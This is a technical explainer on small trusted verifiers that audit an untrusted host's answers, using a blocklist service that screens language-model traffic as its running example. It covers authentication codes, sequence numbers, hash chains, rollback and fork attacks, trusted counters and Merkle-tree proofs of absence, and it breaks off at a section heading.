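# Small trusted verifiers that audit the outputs of an untrusted host

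## What the verifier is trusted with, and what the host can do

Users of many services cannot check the answers they get and mostly take them on trust. For example, a web filter reports that an address is not on a blocklist, a database returns a bank balance, or a classifier marks a text as safe. *VeriDB* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2021) observes that data integrity in the cloud still depends largely on the client's belief that the provider has kept the data and computed the results faithfully. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have worked on an alternative in which a large untrusted system does the heavy work and a much smaller trusted component checks the results before anyone relies on them.

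The host is the large, untrusted system that stores the data and does the filtering or computation. The verifier is the small, trusted component that checks the host's results. The client is the person or program that relies on a result and accepts it only with the verifier's approval. *FastVer* (Arasu, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for a verifier using a table of user names and password hashes. An administrator who can change that table unnoticed can log in as somebody else. FastVer is a key-value store, a database that returns the value stored under a given key. Its host therefore sends each result to a verifier, which signs the results it finds valid, and the client's software rejects anything without that signature.

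### A screening service

Suppose a company screens a language model's traffic. It compares each request with a blocklist of 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, such as web addresses or fingerprints of known files. Requests that pass go to the model, and a classifier, a second model trained to recognise harmful text, then scores the output. The filter's answer for one item, such as allow or block, is its verdict. The company's servers are the host. A verifier with a few kilobytes of protected memory sits next to them.

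At 32 bytes per entry, the blocklist takes up 32 megabytes, but the verifier's 4 kilobytes of memory can hold only 128 entries. The verifier therefore cannot store the list, let alone the classifier, and has to check the host's answers using evidence that the host itself supplies.

A client who receives "allow" from this service wants proof of several separate claims:

- Right list: the host consulted the list that its publisher issued, in the current version.
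- Right item: the verdict belongs to the text that the client submitted.
- Right answer: the list and the named classifier really do give this verdict for this item.
- Right order: updates and requests took effect in a single agreed sequence, so that an entry added and later withdrawn does not come back.
- Nothing skipped: every item went through the filter, and the host dropped no match.

A proof supports only the specific claim it was made for. A host that looks up the wrong item on the right list can supply a valid proof that this item is absent, but that doesn't show whether the requested item is absent. The "right answer" here means only the answer that this list and this classifier give, so a poor classifier's answer can count as right even when it misjudges a harmful text.

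### Terms

The checks draw on a small stock of cryptographic and hardware tools, and on a few words for what a check guarantees.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A short fingerprint of any piece of data. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. | SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns one web address or the whole blocklist into 32 bytes. |
| Commitment | A short hash that fixes a larger piece of data, so that a later change to it is detectable. | The verifier stores 32 bytes for all 1,048,576 entries. Altering one entry changes the hash. |
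| Authentication code (MAC) | A short tag computed from a message and a secret key, which nobody without the key can forge. | The verifier tags "item 7: block". The host can carry the message but cannot turn it into "allow". |
| Signature | A tag made with a private key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. | The publisher signs each update of the blocklist, so the host cannot invent one. |
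| Nonce | A value used only once, which shows that an answer belongs to the present request. | The client sends the number 5,001 and rejects an answer that carries 5,000. |
| Enclave | A region of a processor whose code and memory are isolated from the host's operating system and administrator. | The verifier runs on the company's own server, out of its administrators' reach. |
| Attestation | A statement, signed by a hardware-rooted key, saying which code runs in an enclave. | The client learns that the enclave holds the published verifier and not a copy that approves everything. |
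| Trusted computing base | All code and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. | The verifier, the processor that isolates it, and the client code that checks its tags. |
| Soundness | The property that the check rejects a wrong result, except with a stated small probability. | With an error of 1/2^30, a false "not listed" passes at most about once in a billion tries. |
| Completeness of results | The property that the host left nothing out of its answer. | Asked for every entry under one domain, the host returns all nine and not eight. |
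| Freshness | The property that an answer reflects the latest data and not an older, once valid state. | After this morning's update, yesterday's "allow" no longer passes. |

Completeness is easy to overlook because every item in a truncated answer can be genuine. A sorting routine, for example, must put a set in order without changing its contents, and Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, identifies the second requirement as the hard one to check. *Access Control for Information-Theoretically Secure Key-Document Stores* (2025) uses a hash to detect omissions in a keyword search. The client hashes all the file identifiers it received and compares the result with a digest for that keyword. The two would not match if an identifier were missing.

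The same system also has to deal with false refusals, because a client receives random numbers both when it lacks access rights and when a server computes wrongly. The client therefore runs the step on four servers, of which at most one may be malicious, combines the replies from every group of three, and checks whether the four results agree. A "block" from the screening service also needs evidence, because it too could come from a wrong computation.

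### Why checking can be the smaller job

Splitting a service this way would gain little if checking an answer took as much work as producing it. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) founded the theory of program checking, which concerns problems where checking takes less work than producing the answer. A program checker examines each answer when it arrives, rather than proving the program correct for all inputs or testing it on a sample in advance.

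Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition of a checker. The checker is given a program P that is supposed to solve some problem, an input I and a confidence number k, and it may run P on other inputs of its choosing. With probability at least 1 − 1/2^k, it must output "correct" if P is correct on every input, and "buggy" if P's answer on I is wrong. If P is right on I but wrong elsewhere, the checker may output either. Any solvable problem has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares the answers, so Kompella and Adleman also require a useful checker to run much faster than any program for the problem, not counting its calls to P.

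Their own example is modular exponentiation, the operation underlying RSA encryption. Suppose a program reports that 2^5 leaves the remainder 9 on division by 11, when the true remainder is 10. The checker picks a random exponent, say 3, and asks for 2^3 and 2^8 as well, to which the program correctly replies 8 and 3. Because 2^5 × 2^3 = 2^8, the product 9 × 8 ought to leave the remainder 3. It leaves 6, which exposes the error. (The full checker first tests that the program is right on most exponents, since otherwise the comparison would mean little.)

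For an exponent b, the checker needs on the order of log log b multiplications, compared with log b for the fastest method then known. For a 2,048-bit exponent, that is 11 compared with 2,048, but the constant factors are large. At k = 30, the published checker's loops take more than 20,000 multiplications, while doing the exponentiation directly takes about 3,000. A theoretical advantage of checking over computing can disappear at practical sizes, so each design needs measuring. FastVer performed well when Arasu and colleagues measured it, handling more than 50 million operations a second, within a factor of two of the same store without checks.

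Blum's definition also concerns a faulty program rather than a hostile one. P has one fixed answer to each input, whereas a hostile host can remember earlier questions and adapt. *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, by Naor and Rothblum, describes the later theory of memory checkers as a natural extension of program checking. In that theory, a malicious adversary can control the unreliable store.

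People can also examine a small program closely. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) reports that NASA's flight software cost over $1,000 a line, while ordinary software might cost $10 to $50. It also reports that the mathematical proof of correctness for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. Nobody will do that for a whole cloud database, but it is feasible for a verifier. *FastVer2* (Arasu, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt FastVer's verifier as about 4,100 lines of proven C code, plus about 1,000 lines of proven cryptography.

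FastVer's design already had a machine-checked proof, but proving the code correct still revealed a few bugs in the earlier implementation. The verified implementation has five times lower throughput, which the team attributes mainly to the lack of hardware-accelerated cryptography.

### Where the filter runs

A designer can put the filter inside the trusted part, or leave it with the host and have the verifier check evidence. We call the first layout an "enclosed filter" and the second a "checked filter".

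With an enclosed filter, the host only relays messages between the client and an enclave that holds the list, the classifier and the code to run them. *LSKV* (2024) describes a datastore of this kind, which runs in trusted hardware and keeps the cloud's operators outside the trust boundary. The arrangement is simple, and Arasu and colleagues call it sound and fast as long as everything fits in the enclave. On the Intel processors they considered, an enclave had less than 200 megabytes. The 32-megabyte blocklist would fit, but a classifier with a billion parameters at two bytes each needs 2 gigabytes, ten times that limit. Newer processors have far larger enclaves, so memory is no longer the main objection. A more lasting objection is that every line of filtering code joins the trusted computing base. Lampson (2020), in *Lecture 21 Notes*, remarks that an enclave should be small but that people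 push the boundary. Attestation does not help, because it identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good.

With a checked filter, the host does the lookup or computation outside the verifier and hands over evidence along with the verdict. FastVer works this way, as does *ANCHOR* (2026), a proposal for data centres in which a small trusted mediator treats cached data only as hints until it has verified where the data came from. ANCHOR is still a vision, and its stated next steps include measuring its overhead.

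A crude keyword filter inside the verifier would either flag harmless texts or miss harmful ones. Jackson and colleagues faced the same dilemma when they considered a small safety monitor for self-driving cars that interprets laser readings itself. In snow, many readings come from snowflakes. A monitor that brakes when 10% of the readings are close will stop for snow on an empty road, and one that waits for 90% will miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from obstacles takes complex code, which is hard to examine, so they abandoned the idea. In their design, the main controller selects laser readings signed by the sensor to show that the path is clear, and the monitor only checks the selection.

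The approach works only for claims that have a short argument the verifier can check, such as "This entry is not on the list." There is no such argument for "This text is harmless." Jackson and colleagues note that people use machine learning for perception precisely because no succinct specification is available. The evidence can therefore show at most that a particular classifier produced the verdict.

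The verifier can run on the client, in trusted hardware at the server, or on a trusted machine outside the cloud. According to *Spitz* (2020), checking at the client can be computationally demanding for a low-powered device, while trusted hardware at the server spares the client this work but has limited resources and is open to side-channel attacks. A trusted machine outside the cloud would add a round trip to every operation, an overhead that Arasu and colleagues consider prohibitive. This is why many designs put the verifier in an enclave on the host's hardware.

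### What the host can do

In the FastVer threat model, the adversary completely controls the server around the verifier, including all communication between client and verifier, and the server can depart from its protocol in any way. No guarantee may depend on how the host's software works. In the screening service, whoever controls the host can report "not listed" for a listed item, replay an "allow" from before an update, or leave matches out of an answer. They can also swap two updates so that, for example, an entry the publisher added and then withdrew after an appeal stays on the list.

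The host can also call the verifier's functions in any order and restart it. A restart returns the verifier to its initial state and erases its record of past nonces and commitments, so the host could then present last month's blocklist with evidence that was valid then. FastVer defends against this rollback by keeping a single hash in storage that survives a restart, such as a TPM (a separate security chip) or a public blockchain.

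The model assumes that the adversary cannot break the cryptography or tamper with the enclave's computation and memory, and that the clients are honest and share keys with the verifier. Under these assumptions, Arasu and colleagues guarantee sequential consistency, meaning that every verified output fits a single sequence of the updates made so far. That sequence does not include updates the host never delivered. If the host holds back the publisher's newest entry, other clients will still receive properly signed answers from the older list. Only the publisher has a sign that something is wrong, because it gets no signed confirmation.

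The guarantee also does not cover availability. The host can stop answering or serve one client before another, and it decides whether and when the verifier runs, since the operating system schedules enclave threads, as Lampson notes. The checks provide only detection, and its value depends on when it comes. Some storage systems delay their checks to gain speed, and *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) warns that an application can then go ahead after reading incorrect data. A bank may be able to reverse a payment an hour later, but the screening service cannot recall a text that a user has already read.

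The client also needs a rule for items that arrive without an approval. If it blocks them, the host can shut the service down by withholding approvals. If it lets them through, the host can defeat the filter the same way, without forging anything.

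## Authentication codes and sequence numbers for verdicts

In the screening service, the verifier approves a verdict by attaching a tag, and the client recomputes the tag with the key that the two share. How much an approval proves depends on what goes into the tag. If the tag covered only the word "allow", the host could collect one approval and attach it to every later item. A useful tag covers five fields:

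tag = MAC(key, request nonce, hash of the item, list version, verdict, sequence number)

The list version identifies one exact state of the blocklist, fixed by a hash. The sequence number increases by one with each verdict the verifier issues to this client. Omitting any one of the five fields makes an attack possible.

| Field left out | What the host can do |
|---|---|
| Request nonce | On Monday the host has the verifier approve an address and stores the answer. The publisher lists the address on Wednesday. On Friday the client asks about it and receives the stored "allow", which has the sequence number it expects. |
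| Hash of the item | The client submits a harmful text. The host shows the verifier a harmless one with the client's nonce and returns the "allow". |
| List version | The host withholds this morning's update and obtains a new "allow" under yesterday's list. The client cannot see which list the verdict came from. |
| Verdict | The host changes "block" to "allow". |
| Sequence number | The host deletes twelve "block" verdicts from the stored log. Every remaining record has a valid tag, and someone reading the log later sees no gap. |

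The list version protects only a client that knows which version to expect. If the publisher announces version 43 through a channel the host does not control, the client can reject a verdict made under version 42.

The fields also need fixed lengths. Suppose the verifier writes "block" as 1 and "allow" as 0, then joins the version, verdict and sequence number without separators. A "block" under version 10 with number 1017 and an "allow" under version 1 with number 11017 would both become 1011017, so the same tag would be valid for both.

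It is easy to leave something that matters out of a numbered statement. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from BitTorrent, where users trade pieces of a file. A user gains by hiding some of their pieces, because others then depend on them for longer. Suppose each user must issue numbered, unforgeable statements of what they hold. Mallory receives piece a from Alice and confirms in statement 1 that she holds a. She then receives b from Bob and c from Charlie, and sends both of them the same statement 2, which lists only b and c. Nobody catches her hiding a, because she never put the same number on two different statements and the number 2 matches the two pieces listed. Requiring each statement to also name the piece received last fixes this. Bob now expects a statement ending in b and Charlie one ending in c, so Mallory has to issue statements 2 and 3, and she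 is caught because statement 3 lists only two pieces.

### Deleting, swapping and cutting off records

Sequence numbers work best when each client has its own series. If all clients shared one, a client that received numbers 4, 9 and 11 could not tell whether the host had dropped the others or delivered them to other clients. The network card described in *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025), which tags messages in hardware, therefore keeps separate send and receive counters for each session. The receiving card recomputes the tag and checks that the counter has exactly the next expected value. The drawback of strict numbering is that one missing message holds up all the later ones until the sender's card gets it through.

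A hash chain ties the records together as well. Starting from h_0 = 0, the verifier computes h_i = H(h_{i−1}, record_i) for each new record and keeps only the latest number and hash, about 40 bytes. The host stores the records themselves. Take a log of three verdicts:

- record 1: address A, allow; h_1 = H(0, record 1)
- record 2: address B, block; h_2 = H(h_1, record 2)
- record 3: address C, allow; h_3 = H(h_2, record 3)

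The client asks the host for the log and for a number and hash tagged by the verifier, then recomputes the chain.

| What the host does | What the client finds | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes record 2 | The numbers run 1, 3, and H(h_1, record 3) is not h_3. | At once |
| Swaps records 1 and 2 | The numbers run 2, 1, 3, and the chain ends in a different hash. | At once |
| Changes record 2 to "allow" | The record's tag fails, and so does every hash from h_2 on. | At once |
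| Cuts off record 3 and sends the older tagged pair (2, h_2) | Everything fits. This was the complete log a moment ago. | Only when the client learns that the latest number is 3 |

The sequence numbers inside the tags already make a deletion or swap detectable. The hash chain adds a single 32-byte value that commits to the entire history, so two people can check whether their logs of a million verdicts match by comparing one hash.

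A client can't detect truncation from the log alone, because every prefix of a valid log is also a valid log. The client has to ask the verifier for the latest sequence number and hash, and the authentication code on the reply must cover a new nonce, or the host could answer with an old pair. The host can still refuse to forward the request. The client then knows that it has no proof of the latest state, but it can't tell whether the cause is an attack or a connection failure.

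### Counters and logs in trusted hardware

Sequence numbers help only if the host cannot get the same number assigned to two different records. Making conflicting statements to different parties is called equivocation. Several designs use a small trusted device to prevent it, and they differ in how much the device stores.

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) puts logs inside the trusted part. Its device, A2M, holds the recent entries of each log, along with their sequence numbers and cumulative hashes. The host can append entries but has no command to replace them. A lookup returns a tagged answer even if there is no entry to show, in which case it marks the position as not yet assigned, skipped or forgotten. A separate command, "end", returns the last entry with the requester's nonce, which exposes truncation.

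A2M's "advance" command weakens the chain by letting the host skip ahead and supply the previous hash itself. This is useful when a machine recovers with part of its log missing, but Chun and colleagues point out that after such a skip, two logs can agree on the latest hash and still differ further back. A verifier whose log serves as an audit record would do better without the command, or would have to report every use of it.

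TrInc moves the log to the host's ordinary memory. The trusted device keeps counters and keys, plus a short queue of recent tags in case the power fails before the host has saved them. To log a record, the host sends the device a request to move a counter from its old value c to a new value c′ and bind the record's hash to that step. The device checks that c′ is not below c, then computes a tag over the device's identity, the counter's identity, c, c′ and the hash. Because the tag includes the old value, a tag for a move from 317 to 320 shows that its record used up 318, 319 and 320, which no other tag can cover. A request with c′ = c leaves the counter unchanged and binds the client's nonce to its current value, so it serves the same purpose as A2M's "end".

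Levin and colleagues also argue that a device can hardly use less storage. If it has to tag n messages but has fewer than log2(n) bits of storage, it must be in the same state before two different messages, so it has no record of the first when the host requests a tag for the second. A billion verdicts therefore require at least 30 bits.

Chun and colleagues ran A2M as software on 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 machines, added a one-microsecond delay to each call, and timed the compilation of a program on a replicated file service. Compiling took 28.4 seconds without A2M and 29.5 seconds with the version that protects every step and uses MACs. When they raised the delay to a millisecond, roughly the time needed to call another machine on the same local network, compiling took 193 seconds, or 102 with calls combined in batches. With A2M, the service needed three machines instead of four to withstand one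 malicious machine.

Levin and colleagues put TrInc and A2M on the same smartcard. Appending a record took 188 milliseconds with TrInc and 552 with A2M, while a successful lookup took 0.012 milliseconds with TrInc and 304 with A2M. The lookup times make TrInc's advantage look larger than it is, because its lookup only reads the host's memory. Whoever receives the record still has to check its tag, which takes another 86 milliseconds on the card if the tag uses a shared key.

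TNIC is much faster because it authenticates messages in the network card. Its trusted part holds keys, counters and a circuit that computes the MAC over the message, the counter and the card's identity. Giantsidi and colleagues measured 23 microseconds per tag, 16 of them for moving data to the card and back, and the comparable enclave versions took at least twice as long. The trusted part has 2,114 lines of hardware code. They compare this with about 2.3 million lines, almost all of them in the operating system, for a replicated service that runs wholly inside protected virtual machines.

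They also rebuilt A2M on TNIC, with a log of 100 million entries in ordinary memory. This version handled 158,000 appends and 257 million lookups a second. A version that kept the whole log in an enclave handled 380,000 appends but only 3.8 million lookups a second, because the 9.3-gigabyte log did not fit in the enclave's 94 megabytes of memory. They simulated the card's delays in software for these runs, and the lookup figures again do not include checking a tag.

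TNIC also has machine-checked proofs. Using Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, the team showed that four statements hold in every possible run of their protocol model:

- If a card accepts a message, a genuine card sent it.
- If a card accepts a message, it has already accepted everything sent before it.
- A card accepts messages in the order in which the sender sent them.
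- A card never accepts the same message twice.

The second statement rules out gaps in the middle of a conversation, but no statement covers messages sent after the last accepted one, so truncation is still possible. The proofs also don't cover the hardware code that implements the protocol.

None of these devices checks whether a record is true. If the host submits "address B, allow" to a TrInc device, the device tags it, which only binds the host to that answer. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty response can go undetected if everyone receives the same one. The screening service's verifier must therefore check the host's evidence before issuing a tag.

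### Restarting the verifier with old state

A rollback, unlike a replay, resets the verifier's memory. Suppose the verifier has issued 5,000 verdicts and the host restarts it from a state saved at number 1,000, when the blocklist was at version 30. The next verdict has the client's new nonce, the right item and a valid tag, but it reuses the number 1,001 and is based on the old blocklist. A client that remembers receiving number 5,000 rejects it, but a new client has no earlier number to compare it with.

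An enclave alone does not stop the host from replacing stored state with an older copy. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that an enclave's protection applies only while the program runs, so the host can make the swap once the power is off. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) makes the same point about Intel's SGX enclaves, which guard against replays in main memory but have no direct control over the disk. Encrypting and tagging the saved state does not help, since the old copy was valid too.

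The usual remedy is a hardware counter that can only go up. The verifier increments it each time its state changes and stores the new value in the saved state. After a restart, it accepts only a state whose value matches the counter. Parno, Lorch and colleagues show in *Memoir* how an ordinary crash can ruin this scheme. If the power fails after the counter has moved to 8 but before the new state has reached the disk, the newest saved state still contains 7. The verifier will reject it, and no state containing 8 exists, so the service can never start again.

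Allowing the host to repeat its last request after a crash would solve the problem, except that a dishonest host could claim a crash and submit a different request. Memoir closes this loophole with a hash chain over the requests, whose latest value it keeps in protected permanent memory:

summary_n = H(summary_{n−1}, request_n)

After a crash, the host supplies the previous saved state and the last request. The module hashes the two together and continues only if the result equals the stored summary. The program must be deterministic so that the same request on the same state produces the same answer and gives the host no new information.

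Memoir writes the new summary before it runs the request. Otherwise a host could time a password check, cut the power when the delay indicates a wrong guess, and try again with no record of the failed attempt. Parno and colleagues backed the design with a machine-checked safety proof of 5,816 steps.

The delay and wear come from the permanent memory. Parno and colleagues used a TPM chip, whose specification at the time required it to support only one counter increment every five seconds. Writing to its memory took 34 to 82 milliseconds, and the memory was expected to survive about 100,000 writes, so one write a second would wear it out in under 28 hours. Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request, which by itself limits a verifier that handles one request at a time to about 13 verdicts a second. A faster variant saves 17 of those milliseconds and writes to the memory only twice per boot,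 but it needs a battery-backed power supply to save its summary when the electricity fails.

A busy screening service could reserve numbers in blocks instead. Before issuing number 1, the verifier permanently records 1,000,000, and after any restart it continues from 1,000,001. At 1,000 verdicts a second, it writes about once every 17 minutes, so 100,000 writes last about three years. No number is used twice, but a restart erases the verifier's position within the block. A host could let it issue 700,000 verdicts, cut the power, and present a log that ends at 400,000. Blocklist updates are rarer, so the verifier can make a permanent write for each one, which prevents the host from restoring an old list.

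*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) reports that commercial enclave systems rarely offer counters, and it adds software counters to the trusted layer beneath the enclaves. That layer also records the latest version of each enclave program, because a host could otherwise reinstall an old version with a known flaw and use it to open the saved data.

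Moving a verifier to another machine is also a problem because its hardware counter stays behind. The system in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) transfers the counter's value along with the rest of the state and stops the process if the destination has not loaded it correctly.

Other designs rely on several machines. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues argue that a single platform cannot prevent rollback efficiently, so they enlist other processors. Keshavarzi and colleagues present an algorithm that restores a machine's state from its peers without trusted counters or persistent storage. It tolerates any number of machines rolling back, as long as this does not happen too often. A company that runs all the machines in one data centre and restarts them together would violate that condition.

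### Showing two clients different histories

In a fork, the host shows two clients histories that are identical up to some point and then diverge. Chun and colleagues describe the attack on a storage server with no trusted part, where each client signs its own operations and appends them to a shared log. Client a adds an entry. When client b asks for the log, the server omits that entry from the end, and b adds its own operation to the shortened version. Both logs contain only genuine, signed entries, and the server can keep showing each client a different log indefinitely.

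A single verifier that runs without interruption prevents a fork, because it issues each number once. To create a fork, the host needs two verifier states that share a key. It can get them by rolling the verifier back or, as Matetic and colleagues note, by starting several copies of the program. One copy receives the publisher's updates and serves client a, while the other keeps the old list and serves client b.

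Clients can discover a fork by comparing hashes. For this, the verifier needs a hash chain that covers the whole service, in addition to the separate sequence numbers for each client. If clients a and b have different hashes for position 7, at least one of them has seen a false history. If a has reached position 9 and b only position 7, a looks up its own hash for position 7 and compares it with b's.

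SUNDR, a file store without trusted hardware, works this way, and its clients detect a fork only once two of them on different branches communicate. Comparing what each party has received also adds network traffic. In PeerReview, where witnesses audit each participant's log, the extra communication grows with the square of the number of witnesses. Levin and colleagues calculated that adding TrInc would make this growth linear, because the witnesses would no longer have to exchange what they had received.

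The alternative is to ask the trusted log for its latest entry on every request. Chun and colleagues use A2M this way in a version of SUNDR, so all clients see the same order of events even if the server is malicious. Each operation then requires a call to the trusted device, and clients need the identity of the device and log to expect, or the host could add a second one. If the service grows to ten verifiers, each has its own accurate log, but one of them may be a version behind. The publisher can deal with this by requiring a tagged confirmation of each update from all ten. Levin and colleagues suggest the same for internet name servers, which can otherwise answer with outdated records whose signatures are still valid. A server that has confirmed an update can't later report that it never arrived.

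### When an outsider audits the log

Checking a MAC requires the key, and anyone who has the key can also make a valid tag. This does no harm between the verifier and an honest client. But if a client complains to a regulator that the service let a harmful text through and presents a tagged "allow", the regulator cannot tell whether the verifier or the client made the tag. The verifier would also have to give the regulator the key, and the regulator could then forge verdicts. A signature avoids both problems.

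Signatures are slower than MACs. On Chun and colleagues' machines, creating a signature took 256 microseconds, and a compilation took 61.9 seconds with signatures and 29.5 seconds with MACs. MACs lose some of this advantage when a message has many recipients, because each recipient needs a separate tag.

TrInc offers a compromise in which the shared key never leaves the trusted devices. An auditor with such a device can check a tag but cannot extract the key, and the device adds its own identity to every tag it makes, so the auditor cannot pass off a tag as someone else's. A tag therefore works like a signature for everyone who has a device with the same key, except that the administrator who created the key could forge anything. Levin and colleagues found only a small speed gain on their smartcard, which took 129 milliseconds for a tag with the shared key and 230 for a signature. On an ordinary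 computer, the two kinds of cryptography differed in speed by a factor of more than 500.

The screening service can use its hash chain to reduce the time spent on signing. The verifier gives each client a MAC and signs only the chain's latest hash, say once every 10,000 verdicts. At 1,000 verdicts a second, signing each one would take about a quarter of the processor's time at the speed Chun and colleagues measured, while one signature every ten seconds takes almost none. The auditor checks the signature and recomputes the chain, since altering any of the 10,000 records changes the final hash. The most recent verdicts, up to ten seconds' worth, have no signature yet. If the verifier keeps its latest hash only in working memory, the host can erase these verdicts by cutting the power, and a client's own copy, which has only a MAC, would not convince the auditor.

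## Proving that an item is or is not on a blocklist

The host can prove that an address is on the blocklist by presenting the entry with the publisher's signature. If the address is not listed, the host has no entry to present, but a dishonest host that hides an entry also presents nothing, so the verifier can't tell the two cases apart. Because a "not listed" answer lets the address through, the verifier needs evidence that covers all 1,048,576 entries, although it can look at only a few of them.

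The screening service has to guard mainly against a false "allow", but some blocklists need stronger evidence for a "block". *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes a list that users' own devices consult, for example in encrypted messaging. To prevent the list from silently turning into a tool for censorship or surveillance, the organisations that supply the entries sign each one, and the user's software ignores a match with too few signatures.

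### A hash tree over the sorted list

A Merkle tree is a hierarchy of hashes whose top hash, the root, commits to everything below it. Suppose the publisher's list has eight names in alphabetical order. Each leaf is the hash of one name, and each node above the leaves is the hash of its two children.

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Root | R = H(N03, N47) |
| Upper nodes | N03 = H(N01, N23), N47 = H(N45, N67) |
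| Lower nodes | N01 = H(L0, L1), N23 = H(L2, L3), N45 = H(L4, L5), N67 = H(L6, L7) |
| Leaves | L0 ash, L1 birch, L2 cedar, L3 elm, L4 larch, L5 maple, L6 oak, L7 pine |

The verifier stores only R. To prove that "maple" is on the list, the host sends the name, its position (5) and the three hashes L4, N67 and N03. The verifier then works its way up:

1. L5 = H(maple)
2. N45 = H(L4, L5)
3. N47 = H(N45, N67)
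4. H(N03, N47), which must equal the stored R

The host would have to find different inputs with the same hashes to make the verifier accept an unlisted name as listed. The hash tree for a list of 2^20 entries has 20 levels above the leaves, so a proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, and the verifier computes 21 hashes.

Now suppose the client asks about "hazel". The host presents "elm" and "larch", each with its own path to the root. The verifier checks that both paths end in R, that the two positions are adjacent, and that "hazel" falls between the two names in alphabetical order. If all three checks pass, "hazel" is not on the list, because a sorted list would have it between those two names. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to show that a domain name is not on a blocklist.

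If the verifier didn't check positions, the host could present "ash" and "pine" and appear to prove that every name between them is absent. The verifier can work out each position from the path, reading left as 0 and right as 1. The path from the root to "elm" goes left, right, right, which is 011 in binary, or 3. The path to "larch" goes right, left, left, which is 100, or 4.

Two full paths for the large list are 1,280 bytes, but the host can usually send less because the paths overlap. Half of all neighbouring pairs share a parent and need only 19 hashes in total. The pair in the middle of the list needs 38, and the average is about 20. A proof of absence is therefore usually about one entry longer than a proof of membership.

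One path is enough to prove that a key is absent if it would fall before the first entry in the list or after the last. In an example from *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021), the query is for key B and the smallest key in the list is T. The host proves that T is the leftmost leaf, so B cannot be in the list.

The method depends on the tree's sorting and its number of levels, which the verifier cannot see in a single proof. If "hazel" were misplaced at position 7, the host could still show "elm" and "larch" side by side as proof that "hazel" is not listed. If the verifier accepted paths of any length, the host could stop one level early and present the 64 bytes that make up N23 as an entry. In a large tree, it could easily find two adjacent false entries of this kind with a listed address between them in sort order. The publisher can prevent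 this by signing the number of entries along with the root, or by hashing leaves and inner nodes with different prefixes.

### Sparse trees

A tree over a sorted list is awkward to update. If the publisher adds "aspen" after "ash", every later name moves one place to the right, and most of the hashes change. A sparse Merkle tree avoids this by giving every possible key a permanent place. The version that Arasu and colleagues use for FastVer has 256-bit keys, and the software hashes any other kind of key to that length. Conceptually, the tree has a leaf for each of the 2^256 keys, and nearly all are empty. The host stores only the points where existing keys branch apart.

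Their example has five keys, which begin with 010101, 010110, 010111, 100001 and 100101. Four records describe the branches:

| Record | Prefix | Left branch leads to | Right branch leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | (empty) | 0101 | 100 |
| k1 | 0101 | the key 010101… | 01011 |
| k2 | 100 | the key 100001… | the key 100101… |
| k3 | 01011 | the key 010110… | the key 010111… |

For each branch, the record also contains the hash of whatever the branch leads to. The verifier keeps the root record. To prove what is stored under 010111…, the host sends k1, k3 and the data record, and the verifier checks three hashes, working down from the root.

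To prove that the key 010100… is absent, the host sends only k1. The verifier hashes k1 and compares the result with the hash in the root record. The absent key begins with 0101 followed by 0, so it would have to be in the left branch of k1. That branch leads straight to 010101…, which must therefore be the only key in the database that begins with 01010. The queried key is different, so it is not in the database.

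Arasu and colleagues describe the two-path method as the more complex alternative, but their own records are larger. A branch record holds two keys and two hashes, up to 128 bytes, so the 20 or so records needed for a list of 2^20 entries take roughly 2.5 kilobytes. Adding an entry changes only the records above it, but these always include the root. That slows down a busy database but hardly matters for a list that changes a few times a day. A more serious drawback for a blocklist is that the hash function scatters the keys. "ads.example.com" and "cdn.example.com" end up in unrelated places, so a single proof can't cover everything under "example.com".

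### How the verifier knows which root to use

A host can use the root of an outdated list to produce valid proofs of outdated answers. The publisher therefore signs a short statement containing the list's name, version number, number of entries and root, along with an expiry time. The verifier, which has the publisher's public key built in, accepts the statement only if the signature is valid and the version is higher than the last one it accepted. The name prevents the host from substituting another list by the same publisher, such as a short list of malware sites for a long list of fraudulent ones.

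Expiry limits how long the host can withhold an update. If the publisher signs a new statement every day, even when nothing has changed, an outdated version stops working within a day. But an enclave may have to get the time from the host. In that case, the verifier can include the expiry time in its tag, and the client can check that time against its own clock.

Many publishers offer a signed file without a tree. A verifier with 4 kilobytes of memory can still build the tree in one pass. The host feeds it the entries in order, and the verifier checks that each one sorts after the one before. It needs to keep only one unfinished hash per level, which takes less than 700 bytes. At the same time, it hashes the whole file and compares the result with the hash that the publisher signed. Li and colleagues do something similar in their key-value store, eLSM. When the store merges two sorted lists,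 the enclave rebuilds both old trees to check the input and computes the new root as it writes the output.

Even with a signed list, the publisher could give different people different versions. Thomas and colleagues treat this as a real danger because a government could press the operator to block something in only one region. In their design, the operator hashes each version of the list and appends the hash to a second Merkle tree that serves as a public log. Users receive a signed checkpoint containing the log's root, its size and the time, along with a proof that their version is the newest entry. Anyone with an older checkpoint can ask for a proof that the operator has only added to the log since then.

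The operator could still run two logs, which is the fork from the previous section with the publisher as the suspect. The remedy is again to compare checkpoints. Either users fetch the checkpoint from a public bulletin board, or independent witnesses sign it after checking that it is consistent with all earlier ones. The log makes a secret list detectable but can't prevent a supplier from adding harmless material to the common list, so Thomas and colleagues also give selected auditors access to the original items.

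### Answers with several entries

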